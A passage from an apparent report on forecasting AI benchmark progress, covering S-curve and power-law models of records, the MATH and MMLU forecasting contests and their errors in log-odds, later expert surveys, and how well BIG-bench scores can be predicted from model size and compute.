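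The new site can hold several metrics for one benchmark and, for tests of coding agents, information about the software around the model. Its selection of papers is a drawback for fitting curves. At launch, Niels had included only high-impact papers that he already knew to be state of the art. A leaderboard made this way is a good guide to the best current system, but it lacks most of the earlier and weaker results that form the lower half of an S-curve.

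*League* (2025) describes another automated method, in which a language model reads the tables in papers on a given topic and keeps only the five datasets that appear most often. This excludes little-used benchmarks, including any that are too new or too hard to have appeared in many papers.

### Charts that compare scores with human performance

Benchmarks with different metrics need a common scale to be plotted on one chart, and human performance is a popular choice. Stanford University's annual AI Index tracks a small selection of benchmarks and compares many of them with human scores. Ott and colleagues cite its 2021 edition, which reported that gains in computer vision were flattening while language systems were outpacing the available tests.

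Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew a widely copied chart in which every benchmark starts at −1 and reaches human performance at 0. The company Contextual AI published an updated version in 2023, using Papers with Code to find many of the scores, and gave the formula:

scaled score = (X − H) / |B − H|

Here X is a system's score, H is the human score, and B is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If B is 70% and H is 90%, a system that scores 85% gets a value of −0.25. The formula assumes that higher scores are better. For an error rate, the starting point would be +1, so the chart's maker has to reverse such metrics first.

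The slope of each line depends heavily on the starting score. Suppose humans score 90% on two tests, and the first systems scored 40% on one and 80% on the other. The same gain of five percentage points moves the first line up by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, so progress looks five times as fast on the second test.

The human score does not mark the ceiling either. A system can pass it and keep improving, or run into faulty questions before reaching it. Both charts use "saturation" to mean the point at which systems overtake people. Ott and colleagues use the term differently, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* computes a saturation score from leaderboard data.

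Kiela and colleagues designed their chart to argue for a new kind of test, in which people keep writing questions that the current best system gets wrong. They did not claim that crossing zero meant human-like ability. The best systems scored above 90% on two older tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50% in the later rounds of a test of the same skill that people had written to fool such systems. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

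### Rescaling each benchmark by its own results

Human scores exist for only some benchmarks, and almost none has a carefully measured floor and ceiling. Ott and colleagues wanted to map the whole of computer vision and language processing, so they needed a scale that required neither. They used the Intelligence Task Ontology and covered 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks. They give the period as 2008 to mid-2021 in their methods section, but elsewhere they mention a mid-2022 cutoff and cite a data export from July 2022.

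The researchers first adjusted the metrics so that a higher value always meant a better result. For 662 metrics, everyone agreed on which direction was better, such as higher for accuracy. Another 87 had conflicting directions on different leaderboards because of errors in the data, and the researchers settled those by hand. They then inverted every metric for which lower is better.

For each new record they calculated a relative improvement:

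r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record, R_(i−1) the previous record, A the first result on the benchmark and M the last record. The relative improvements on a benchmark add up to 1, so each one is a share of all the progress to date. Suppose the first four records on a benchmark are 50%, 60%, 65% and 66%, and some years later a model sets a fifth record of 82%.

| Record | Score | Relative improvement, after four records | Relative improvement, after five records |
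|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none (starting point) | none (starting point) |
| 2 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 82% | not yet known | 0.50 |

After four records, the benchmark appears to have levelled off, because the last gain is only 6% of the total. After five, the last gain is half of the total, and the fourth record has moved from the top of the scale to the middle. Its score hasn't changed, but the formula always sets the latest record as the top of the scale, whether the true ceiling is 67% or 100%. The rescaled curve therefore doesn't show how much room is left for improvement.

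A forecaster who needs to know the ceiling must go back to the raw scores and the questions. The scaling works better for seeing when large gains happened across many tasks, which was Ott and colleagues' purpose. On their map of language processing, for example, large relative gains cluster slightly around 2018 and 2019.

### Three shapes among 1,079 trajectories

To see which shapes progress curves take, Ott and colleagues used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves without labelled examples. They included only series of records with at least five entries spanning at least a year. This left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several metrics.

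| Shape | Trajectories | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (labelling photographs) |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in videos) |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

None of the three groups is an S-curve, but that does not show that S-curves are rare. Ott and colleagues didn't fit logistic curves, and any one of their shapes can be part of one. Take curve A from the earlier example, which reaches its midpoint at year 4. If a tracker covers only some of its years and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, the result depends on which years those are:

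| Years covered | Yearly scores | Rescaled scores | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.2, 1.1, 4.7, 18.2 | 0, 0.05, 0.25, 1 | Stagnation, then a burst |
| 3 to 5 | 18.2, 50.0, 81.8 | 0, 0.50, 1 | Continuous growth |
| 5 to 8 | 81.8, 95.3, 98.9, 99.8 | 0, 0.75, 0.95, 1 | Early saturation |

We therefore can't determine from the three counts what share of benchmarks follow a logistic curve. A burst could be the steep part of an ordinary S-curve, or a second S-curve that began when a new method replaced one that had stopped yielding gains. Distinguishing between these requires the unscaled scores, and often some knowledge of what the record-setting system did differently.

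Ott and colleagues concluded that gains on specific tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern, and that progress remains "rather unpredictable". They attribute this partly to poor benchmarking practice and partly to real bursts in capability. Some bursts occur when researchers borrow a method from another field. They adapted convolutional networks from computer vision to classify text, and later adapted transformers from language to process images. Nobody could have predicted the gains from image transformers by fitting a curve to earlier image scores, because the method came from work on a different task. The logistic curve is a common approximation to progress on a bounded test, but the data don't justify assuming that a particular benchmark will follow a single one.

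The groups also include only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks, or about 17%. They are likely to under-represent tests on which scores stayed near the floor for years, because a test can't collect five records if nobody can set a new one. Only 51% of all the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates, and fitting a logistic curve to just three points leaves none to check the fit.

### How missing and selective results change a curve

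Some of the apparent bursts and halts may come from gaps in the data. To estimate how much was missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 and found that 14 (3.84%) reported new state-of-the-art results. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain such results. Papers with Code had 95, about a third of that estimate.

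The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 papers. A standard 95% interval for the coverage runs from about 20% to 54%. The description of the check is also slightly ambiguous. One passage suggests that the readers looked only for records missing from Papers with Code. If all 14 were of that kind, coverage would be closer to a quarter.

Ott and colleagues considered a third sufficient for conclusions about thousands of benchmarks together. They also cite an earlier analysis, which found that coverage was good and that most of the omitted papers had few citations. For a single benchmark, however, one missing record can change the shape of the curve, even if the paper reporting it has few citations.

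Suppose the true best scores at the end of seven successive years are 20%, 30%, 45%, 62%, 75%, 84% and 89%, a smooth S-curve. If the tracker has only the first, fifth and seventh results, its SOTA line is 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 75%, 75% and 89%. Steady progress looks like three years of stagnation and then a leap of 55 points. Missing results also make progress look late. The true score passed 60% in the fourth year, but the tracker's SOTA line passed it in the fifth.

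Selective reporting, by contrast, inflates scores. Researchers who train a system several times may publish only the best run, which is then the one recorded by a site that takes one result per paper. If the scores of ten runs of the same system vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average be about 1.5 points above their mean. This hardly matters in the steep part of the curve, but near the ceiling, where a new record may add a few tenths of a point, recorded scores can keep rising even though the systems have not improved.

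Before fitting a curve, a forecaster should look for papers the tracker missed wherever results stay flat for a long time, and check whether the system behind any jump took the same test under the same conditions as earlier systems.

### Forecasting the size of the next record

Erdil and Sevilla (2023) also had too few data points per benchmark. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, they tried to predict new records without fitting an S-curve to each benchmark. They began with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because some games have a long series of world records. In 25 series with a total of 1,731 records, each improvement tended to be smaller than the one before, and the decline closely followed a power law.

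They then applied the idea to AI. From Papers with Code they took 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. They converted all scores to error rates and measured each improvement as the fall in the log-odds of an error. This is the same as the rise in the log-odds of a correct answer when the ceiling is 100%. If d_n is the improvement from record n to record n + 1, the model is

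ln(d_n) = α + β·ln(n) + random error

so a typical improvement is exp(α)·n^β. A negative β makes improvements shrink as records accumulate. Each benchmark has its own α, which the model treats as a draw from a normal distribution shared by all benchmarks, while β is in effect the same for all of them. This is what allows the method to work with short series. A benchmark with only three improvements gets an α close to the average, adjusted a little towards its own history, and takes its rate of decline from the whole collection.

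The fitted averages were α = −1.545 and β = −0.573. With these values, the typical first improvement is 0.21 in log-odds, the second 0.14 and the tenth 0.06. A system starting at 50% accuracy would reach about 55% after the first improvement and about 73% after the tenth, which would add only 1.1 points.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on 254 benchmarks with at least four record-setting results each. They hid the final improvement on each benchmark and predicted its size from the rest. They compared the model with a baseline that always predicts no improvement, and with a version in which improvements shrink exponentially instead of by a power law.

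| Method | Mean L² error | Mean L¹ error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

Both measures average the size of the errors, and L² gives more weight to large ones. The power law beat the baseline by a margin that chance would very rarely produce, but its lead over exponential decay was too small to show which of the two is right.

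The baseline was easy to beat because it predicted no improvement, and every hidden result was an improvement. The test shows that the model can estimate how large the next record will be if there is one, but the model does not predict when a record will come. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla added a model of the waiting times and forecast records eight weeks ahead with a mean L² error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the baseline. They started those forecasts only after a game had at least 15 records. No AI benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements, and they made no such forecast for AI.

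Because the model uses the number of records but not their dates, it also can't detect a halt. It treats a benchmark whose last record is three years old the same as one whose last record came yesterday. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Ott and colleagues, who placed about a third of their trajectories in the group with early saturation or stagnation. Erdil and Sevilla concluded from similar data that AI benchmarks were generally far from saturated. They based this on the value of β, which was −0.573. If β were below −1, improvements would shrink so fast that their sum would be finite and the error rate would level off above zero. At −0.573 the sum has no limit, so the error rate would eventually approach zero.

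If faulty questions limit a test's highest achievable score to 92%, the log-odds can't rise above 2.44, however many records follow. Erdil and Sevilla expected most benchmarks to have some such limit and thought the pattern of improvement would change as scores approached it, but they saw no sign of this in their data. The data averaged 3.8 improvements per benchmark, so a late slowdown on some of them would be hard to see.

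Smaller improvements per record don't necessarily mean slower progress. If teams publish twice as often, each record may be half the size while the score rises just as fast over a year. Gaps in Papers with Code make improvements look larger. When two of three successive records are missing, three small improvements appear as one large one, and the model assigns the wrong position to every later record.

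Erdil and Sevilla also considered whether records could result from repeated luck. If every attempt were a random draw from a fixed distribution, each wait between records would be on average about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The gaps in their data were roughly constant or grew slowly, so they rejected this explanation. It could still hold if the number of attempts grew exponentially, but they objected that a model with that much freedom could fit almost any series.

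The model is least precise about sudden gains. Its random error is so large that the top of the 95% range for a single improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times the size of recent ones would occur about once in 50 records. A benchmark with a dozen records would probably have none. A collection of 1,552 improvements would have about 30, but forecasters cannot use the model to predict which benchmarks they will be on.

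## MATH and MMLU: forecasts by people compared with later scores

Unlike Erdil and Sevilla's model, human forecasters can read the questions, follow the methods that laboratories are trying and judge how many teams will work on a test. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which forecasters gave probabilities for benchmark scores on specified future dates. Two of its four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became standard examples of AI improving faster than predicted, although the later record is more mixed.

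### The two tests in 2021

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built both MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of high-school competition problems without answer options, so the floor from guessing is close to zero. The best system scored 6.9% in March 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and thought that if that trend continued, large gains would require better algorithms. Steinhardt recalls at least one person calling the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

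MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. Guessing gives a floor of 25%, and the midpoint between that and a perfect score is 62.5%. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 with a few example questions in its prompt, and 53.9% for GPT-3 after further training. It dates the GPT-3 scores to July 2020, before the test was published in January 2021, so its dates are probably those of the models. When the contest began, MMLU was somewhat below the middle of its S-curve and MATH was still in the lower tail.

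### The Hypermind contest and its first results

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Such platforms typically use a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected payment by reporting the probabilities they believe. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people. This averaged about $80 per person, or $20 per question, although questions about later years paid more.

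The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, in which systems recognise actions in videos, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, in which they label small pictures that someone has altered to fool them. These were the crowd's forecasts for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
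| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical text. Google released it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, and it raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the forecasts had resolved a day earlier, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

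In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt considers whether low pay or the software explains the misses. Hypermind's interface capped how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% confident that it would not have done so for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without this cap. The actual score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Poor incentives may have made the crowd's forecasts worse, but they can't account for most of the error on MATH.

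### The MATH forecast in log-odds

The 2021 crowd expected MATH scores of about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt described this as accelerating progress, which it is in percentage points. In log-odds, with a ceiling of 100%, it is close to a straight line:

| Date | 2021 forecast | Forecast log-odds | Best score | Actual log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6.9% (known) | −2.60 | 6.9% | −2.60 |
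| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| January 2025 | 41% (interpolated) | −0.36 | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | | |

The forecasts closely followed a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.67 a year and a midpoint around May 2025. The actual score passed 50% in June 2022, almost three years earlier.

The crowd's forecast missed by 37.6 percentage points in 2022 and 48.6 in 2023. In log-odds, the error grew only from 1.94 to 2.15, so nearly all of the 2023 error was carried forward from 2022. A forecast that started from Minerva's 50.3% and kept the steepness of the crowd's original curve would have given 66% for June 2023, compared with an actual score of 69.6%.

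The forecast steepness was also too low over a longer period. From June 2022 to January 2025 the log-odds rose by about 1.16 a year, compared with the forecast 0.67. By January 2025 the forecast was 3.26 too low in log-odds. The 2022 leap accounts for 1.94 of that, or about three-fifths, and faster progress than forecast since then accounts for the rest.

Several changes of method produced that leap. Steinhardt lists more mathematical training data, web-scraping that no longer filtered out formulas, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Minerva also generated many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. This added almost 17 points, but Minerva would have scored about 33% without it, still far above the forecast. Model size mattered less, as the largest version scored about 7 points more than one with roughly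 a ninth as many parameters. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* was broadly right that better methods were necessary, but they arrived sooner than the crowd expected.

MMLU had no comparable jump. The record rose from 53.9% to 60.0% with DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, then to 67.5% with Chinchilla in March 2022. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained better, so improved methods contributed here too. Measured from MMLU's floor of 25%, the crowd's forecast was off by 0.56 in log-odds, less than a third of its error on MATH. The score was near the steepest part of its curve, where a modest error about the pace of progress shifts the forecast by many points.

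A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that forecasters could have used the history of other new tests. On LAMBADA, where a system must predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader argued that so few methods had been tried on MATH that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight.

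### Forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts, starting from a one-hour exercise with his research group in July 2022. The record on MATH had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would have led to 85% by June 2023. Since scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, the group assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. They also listed likely improvements, such as a better way to choose among Minerva's solutions, and again got 71%. Allowing for a 12% chance of no significant progress lowered the estimate. Steinhardt then raised his median to 73%, partly to match Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers.

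| Forecaster, summer 2022 | MATH median | MMLU median |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | About 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt forecast wide ranges. He gave an 80% chance that the MATH score would fall between 55% and 90%, and for MMLU he put the 18th percentile at 74% and the 75th at 89%. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th of his MMLU forecast.

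Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low even on the evidence available in July 2022. Chinchilla held the overall record, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a system with the strengths of both would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Steinhardt noted at the time that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. The forecast was too low by 0.88 in log-odds, a larger error than in Hypermind's MMLU forecast the year before.

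On MATH, by contrast, Metaculus and Steinhardt both overestimated the score. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a community median of 76.3% for June 2023, with the middle half of forecasts between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, below that range and closer to Hypermind's lower forecast. It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on a version of GPT-4 with further training. Steinhardt notes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the same paper contains a result about 10 points higher, which he excluded because the researchers had used training data that the contest did not allow. Counting it would have turned both overestimates into underestimates.

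Steinhardt also checked whether the reasons behind his forecast had been right. He put the MATH gain at 18 points (the two records are 19.3 points apart) and attributed 8 to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2 to more training data. He subtracted 1 because GPT-4 received less training specific to mathematics than Minerva. He had foreseen most of these causes, but had forgotten that new models also train on more data and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respect.

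Later accounts make this record sound more uniform than it was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) both systematically underestimated progress, and that only the experts improved in the second year. Steinhardt did rank the experts higher, but his own good record rested on two results, and he had to judge the experts and superforecasters indirectly. Their forecasts came from a separate tournament that asked about 2024, so he compared them with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for that year.

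### How the two tests ended

The best MATH scores were close to the maximum by the end of 2024. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The community's final median was 95%, but people could update their forecasts until the question closed, so it is a weak test of long-range forecasting. The Metaculus forecast of July 2022 for June 2025 is a better test. It was 88%, and the actual score was already almost 7 points higher half a year before that date.

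The same forecasters were much closer on MMLU, where they expected 93% by June 2025. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, and OpenAI reported 92.3% for o1 in September 2024. The record rose 19 points in the year before GPT-4 but only 6 in the following year and a half.

Faulty questions explain part of the flattening. In 2024 researchers rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand to make a corrected set called MMLU-Redux, and estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain an error. If a perfect system lost marks on all of them, the ceiling would be 93.5%, close to the 94% in Krakauer's logistic fit. The true ceiling is probably higher, because some of the errors are only ambiguities.

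With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of MMLU scores rose by 1.24 in the year before GPT-4 and by only 0.44 a year afterwards. With a ceiling of 93.5%, the figures are 1.67 and 1.25, so most of the apparent slowdown disappears. However, this calculation is very sensitive to the ceiling because the later score, 92.3%, is so close to it.

### The tournament of 2022 and the survey of 2025

The tournament that Steinhardt could judge only indirectly now has outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, and its organisers scored the first 38 resolved questions in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

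| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These probabilities depend partly on how broadly one defines each outcome, so the gap between the groups is more informative than any single figure. That gap supports Steinhardt's ranking. The superforecasters' advantage in other fields did not extend to AI benchmarks, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected plants to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the total was 0.01 million. Their low AI forecasts therefore did not come from a general habit of underestimating technological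 progress.

A survey for the end of 2025 produced better forecasts. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, collected answers from 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and social media. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) gives the survey dates as 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 partway through. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, with differences in log-odds added for a ceiling of 100%:

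| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |

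A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests AI systems on machine-learning research tasks, using a scale where human experts score 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Some people predicted more than 1.82, which appears to be the highest possible average score.

The FrontierMath forecasts were less accurate than their overall median of 40% suggests, because it combined two groups who erred in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that the median of forecasts made before o3's announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. OSWorld's starting score and result are hard to compare because its designers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

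On Cybench, some respondents thought the test was too hard for scores to rise quickly. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned that scores on the steep part of an S-curve soon reach the top, so they forecast close to 90%. This reasoning failed over the one-year period, though they may have been right about the eventual ceiling.

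The respondents who gave 80% intervals were well calibrated overall. Their intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, including 87% on SWE-bench Verified, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. But respondents tended to expect fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, so their accuracy does not show that forecasters in general had corrected their earlier bias.

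### LiveCodeBench Pro and the expert panel of 2025–26

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a broader panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

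A reader commenting on the results explained how the record could rise so fast. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. At the time of the survey, the top models had each solved one problem, but different ones, three in total. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 problems in about one of every 20 runs of the test. Luck may therefore have contributed to the score, especially since the question counts the best result from any model. But the panel was forecasting that maximum, so it had reason to forecast higher for a small test with many entrants.

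In a later survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). After that, the forecast could have proved right only if progress had almost stopped for the rest of the year.

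### Where on the curve people underestimate

Across these contests, underestimates are more common than overestimates and usually larger. Many of the largest underestimates in percentage points were for scores that ended near the middle of the curve, but this scale exaggerates that pattern. An underestimate of 0.5 in log-odds equals about 12 percentage points when the forecast is 50% and about 2 when it is 95%.

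In log-odds, the two largest errors were on MATH in 2022 (1.94) and LiveCodeBench Pro (1.12), where the best system had been scoring only about 7%. The next largest were on Cybench (1.03), where the best score had been 35%, and in Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 (0.96), where it had been 67.5%. The overestimates on SWE-bench Verified and on MATH in 2023 came after the best score had reached at least 50%. This fits the idea that people underestimate what a new method can do on a test that looks hopeless, then sometimes overcorrect after seeing a large jump in scores. FrontierMath also fits, since the median forecast was too low before o3's jump and too high after it, but these are too few benchmarks to confirm the explanation.

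The forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU are not independent. One better language model can raise scores on several tests at once, so a single unexpected advance may appear as several errors. The two benchmarks also attracted attention partly because the forecasts had failed so badly. An earlier analysis of Metaculus questions on a wider range of AI subjects found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred.

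## BIG-bench: predicting task scores from model size and training compute

The contests on MATH and MMLU asked for scores on a given date, so forecasters had to guess both when laboratories would train larger models and how well those models would do. Replacing the date with model size or training compute removes the first of these guesses. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models of this period it is roughly

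C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Scores still tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against compute instead of time, usually on a logarithmic scale, so the steepness k is now per tenfold increase in compute. The ceiling is just as hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. But a developer can train a series of small models and measure their scores before paying for a large one, while a forecaster who works with dates has to wait for each new data point.

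Models trained with about the same compute can score very differently, as when Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. The PaLM model had also used less compute, so better data or design probably made the difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and similar methods can also shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute. A curve of scores against compute therefore describes only one way of building models, and predicting when a score will be reached also requires predicting when someone will use that much compute.

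### The BIG-bench collection

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of over 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers contributed. The tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, biology, common sense, social bias and other subjects. In one task the model names a film from a row of emoji, and in others it unscrambles words, does arithmetic or answers questions in Persian. The organisers wanted to extrapolate future capabilities as well as measure current ones, so they tested model families with many sizes.

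The BIG-bench paper also scores each task on "linearity", the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale, and "breakthroughness", the extent to which a model learns the task only beyond some critical size.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, assembled 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They left out tasks with fewer than 100 examples and tasks on which every model scored zero. Both exclusions are sensible for fitting a predictor, but the tasks on which every model scored zero include some of those most likely to improve unexpectedly later.

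### Do a task's gains predict its next gain?

Alyssa Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, posted on the LessWrong forum in May 2022, used scores from the Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM papers to test whether tasks that improved a lot from one model to the next also improved a lot at the following step. For Gopher, she compared each BIG-bench task's gain from a small version to the 7-billion-parameter version with its gain from 7 to 280 billion parameters. The correlation was about zero, as it was for the subjects of MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

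She had expected a positive correlation, because some tasks should be easy and improve quickly at every step. Several readers attributed the result to noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of 5 points. One reader added that 62 tasks measured on the same few models are closer to one independent observation than to 62.

Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative. If the middle model gets lucky on a task, its score is too high, so the first gain looks too large and the second too small. This is regression to the mean. If every score has independent noise with variance σ², the two observed gains g₁ and g₂ satisfy

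Cov(g₁, g₂) = Cov(true g₁, true g₂) − σ²

If the scores were only noise, the correlation would be −0.5. Vance found a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, whose scores were close to chance.

Her reply rules out pure noise, but not a mixture of noise and real differences between tasks. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and each task's true gain is the same at both steps, but these gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The covariance is then 25 − 25 = 0, even though each task's true gain predicts its next one perfectly. Vance reasonably objected that the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time, but several of her comparisons used the same Gopher scores and so were not independent.

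Other readers showed that a near-zero correlation could arise with hardly any noise. Each task may follow its own S-curve, with an unknown midpoint. Gopher's 7-billion and 280-billion-parameter versions differ in size by a factor of 40, enough for some tasks to go from guessing to their ceiling in one step. A task that reaches its ceiling in the first step can't improve in the second, and earlier scores don't reveal which tasks will improve only in the second. Only tasks that climb slowly enough to improve across both steps raise the correlation.

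This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise in a straight line, so converting the scores to log-odds should have restored some of the correlation. Vance tried this on the Gopher data, with and without an allowance for guessing on MMLU, and still found no correlation. One reader found a closer relationship in the logarithms of the error rates, particularly among the smaller models. Vance's result is good evidence against predicting a task's next gain from its last one, but it does not test whether a curve fitted to many models can predict a larger model's score.

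### Errors on larger models

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted sigmoid curves to scores against training compute, using eleven model architectures that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. He then hid the results of larger models and predicted them from those of smaller ones. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions for the average score on BIG-bench Hard, a subset of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-bench tasks, the average error was 18 points. These predictions were still clearly better than chance, but on a four-option task, 18 points is almost a quarter of the range between random guessing (25%) and a perfect score.

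Ye and colleagues found a similar difficulty with a different method. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, its size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy depended on which results they held back:

| Results held back | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | over 95% | under 5 points |
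| All prompts with three examples | 93% | 6 points |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 70% | 13 points |
| The largest PaLM model | 15% | 27 points |

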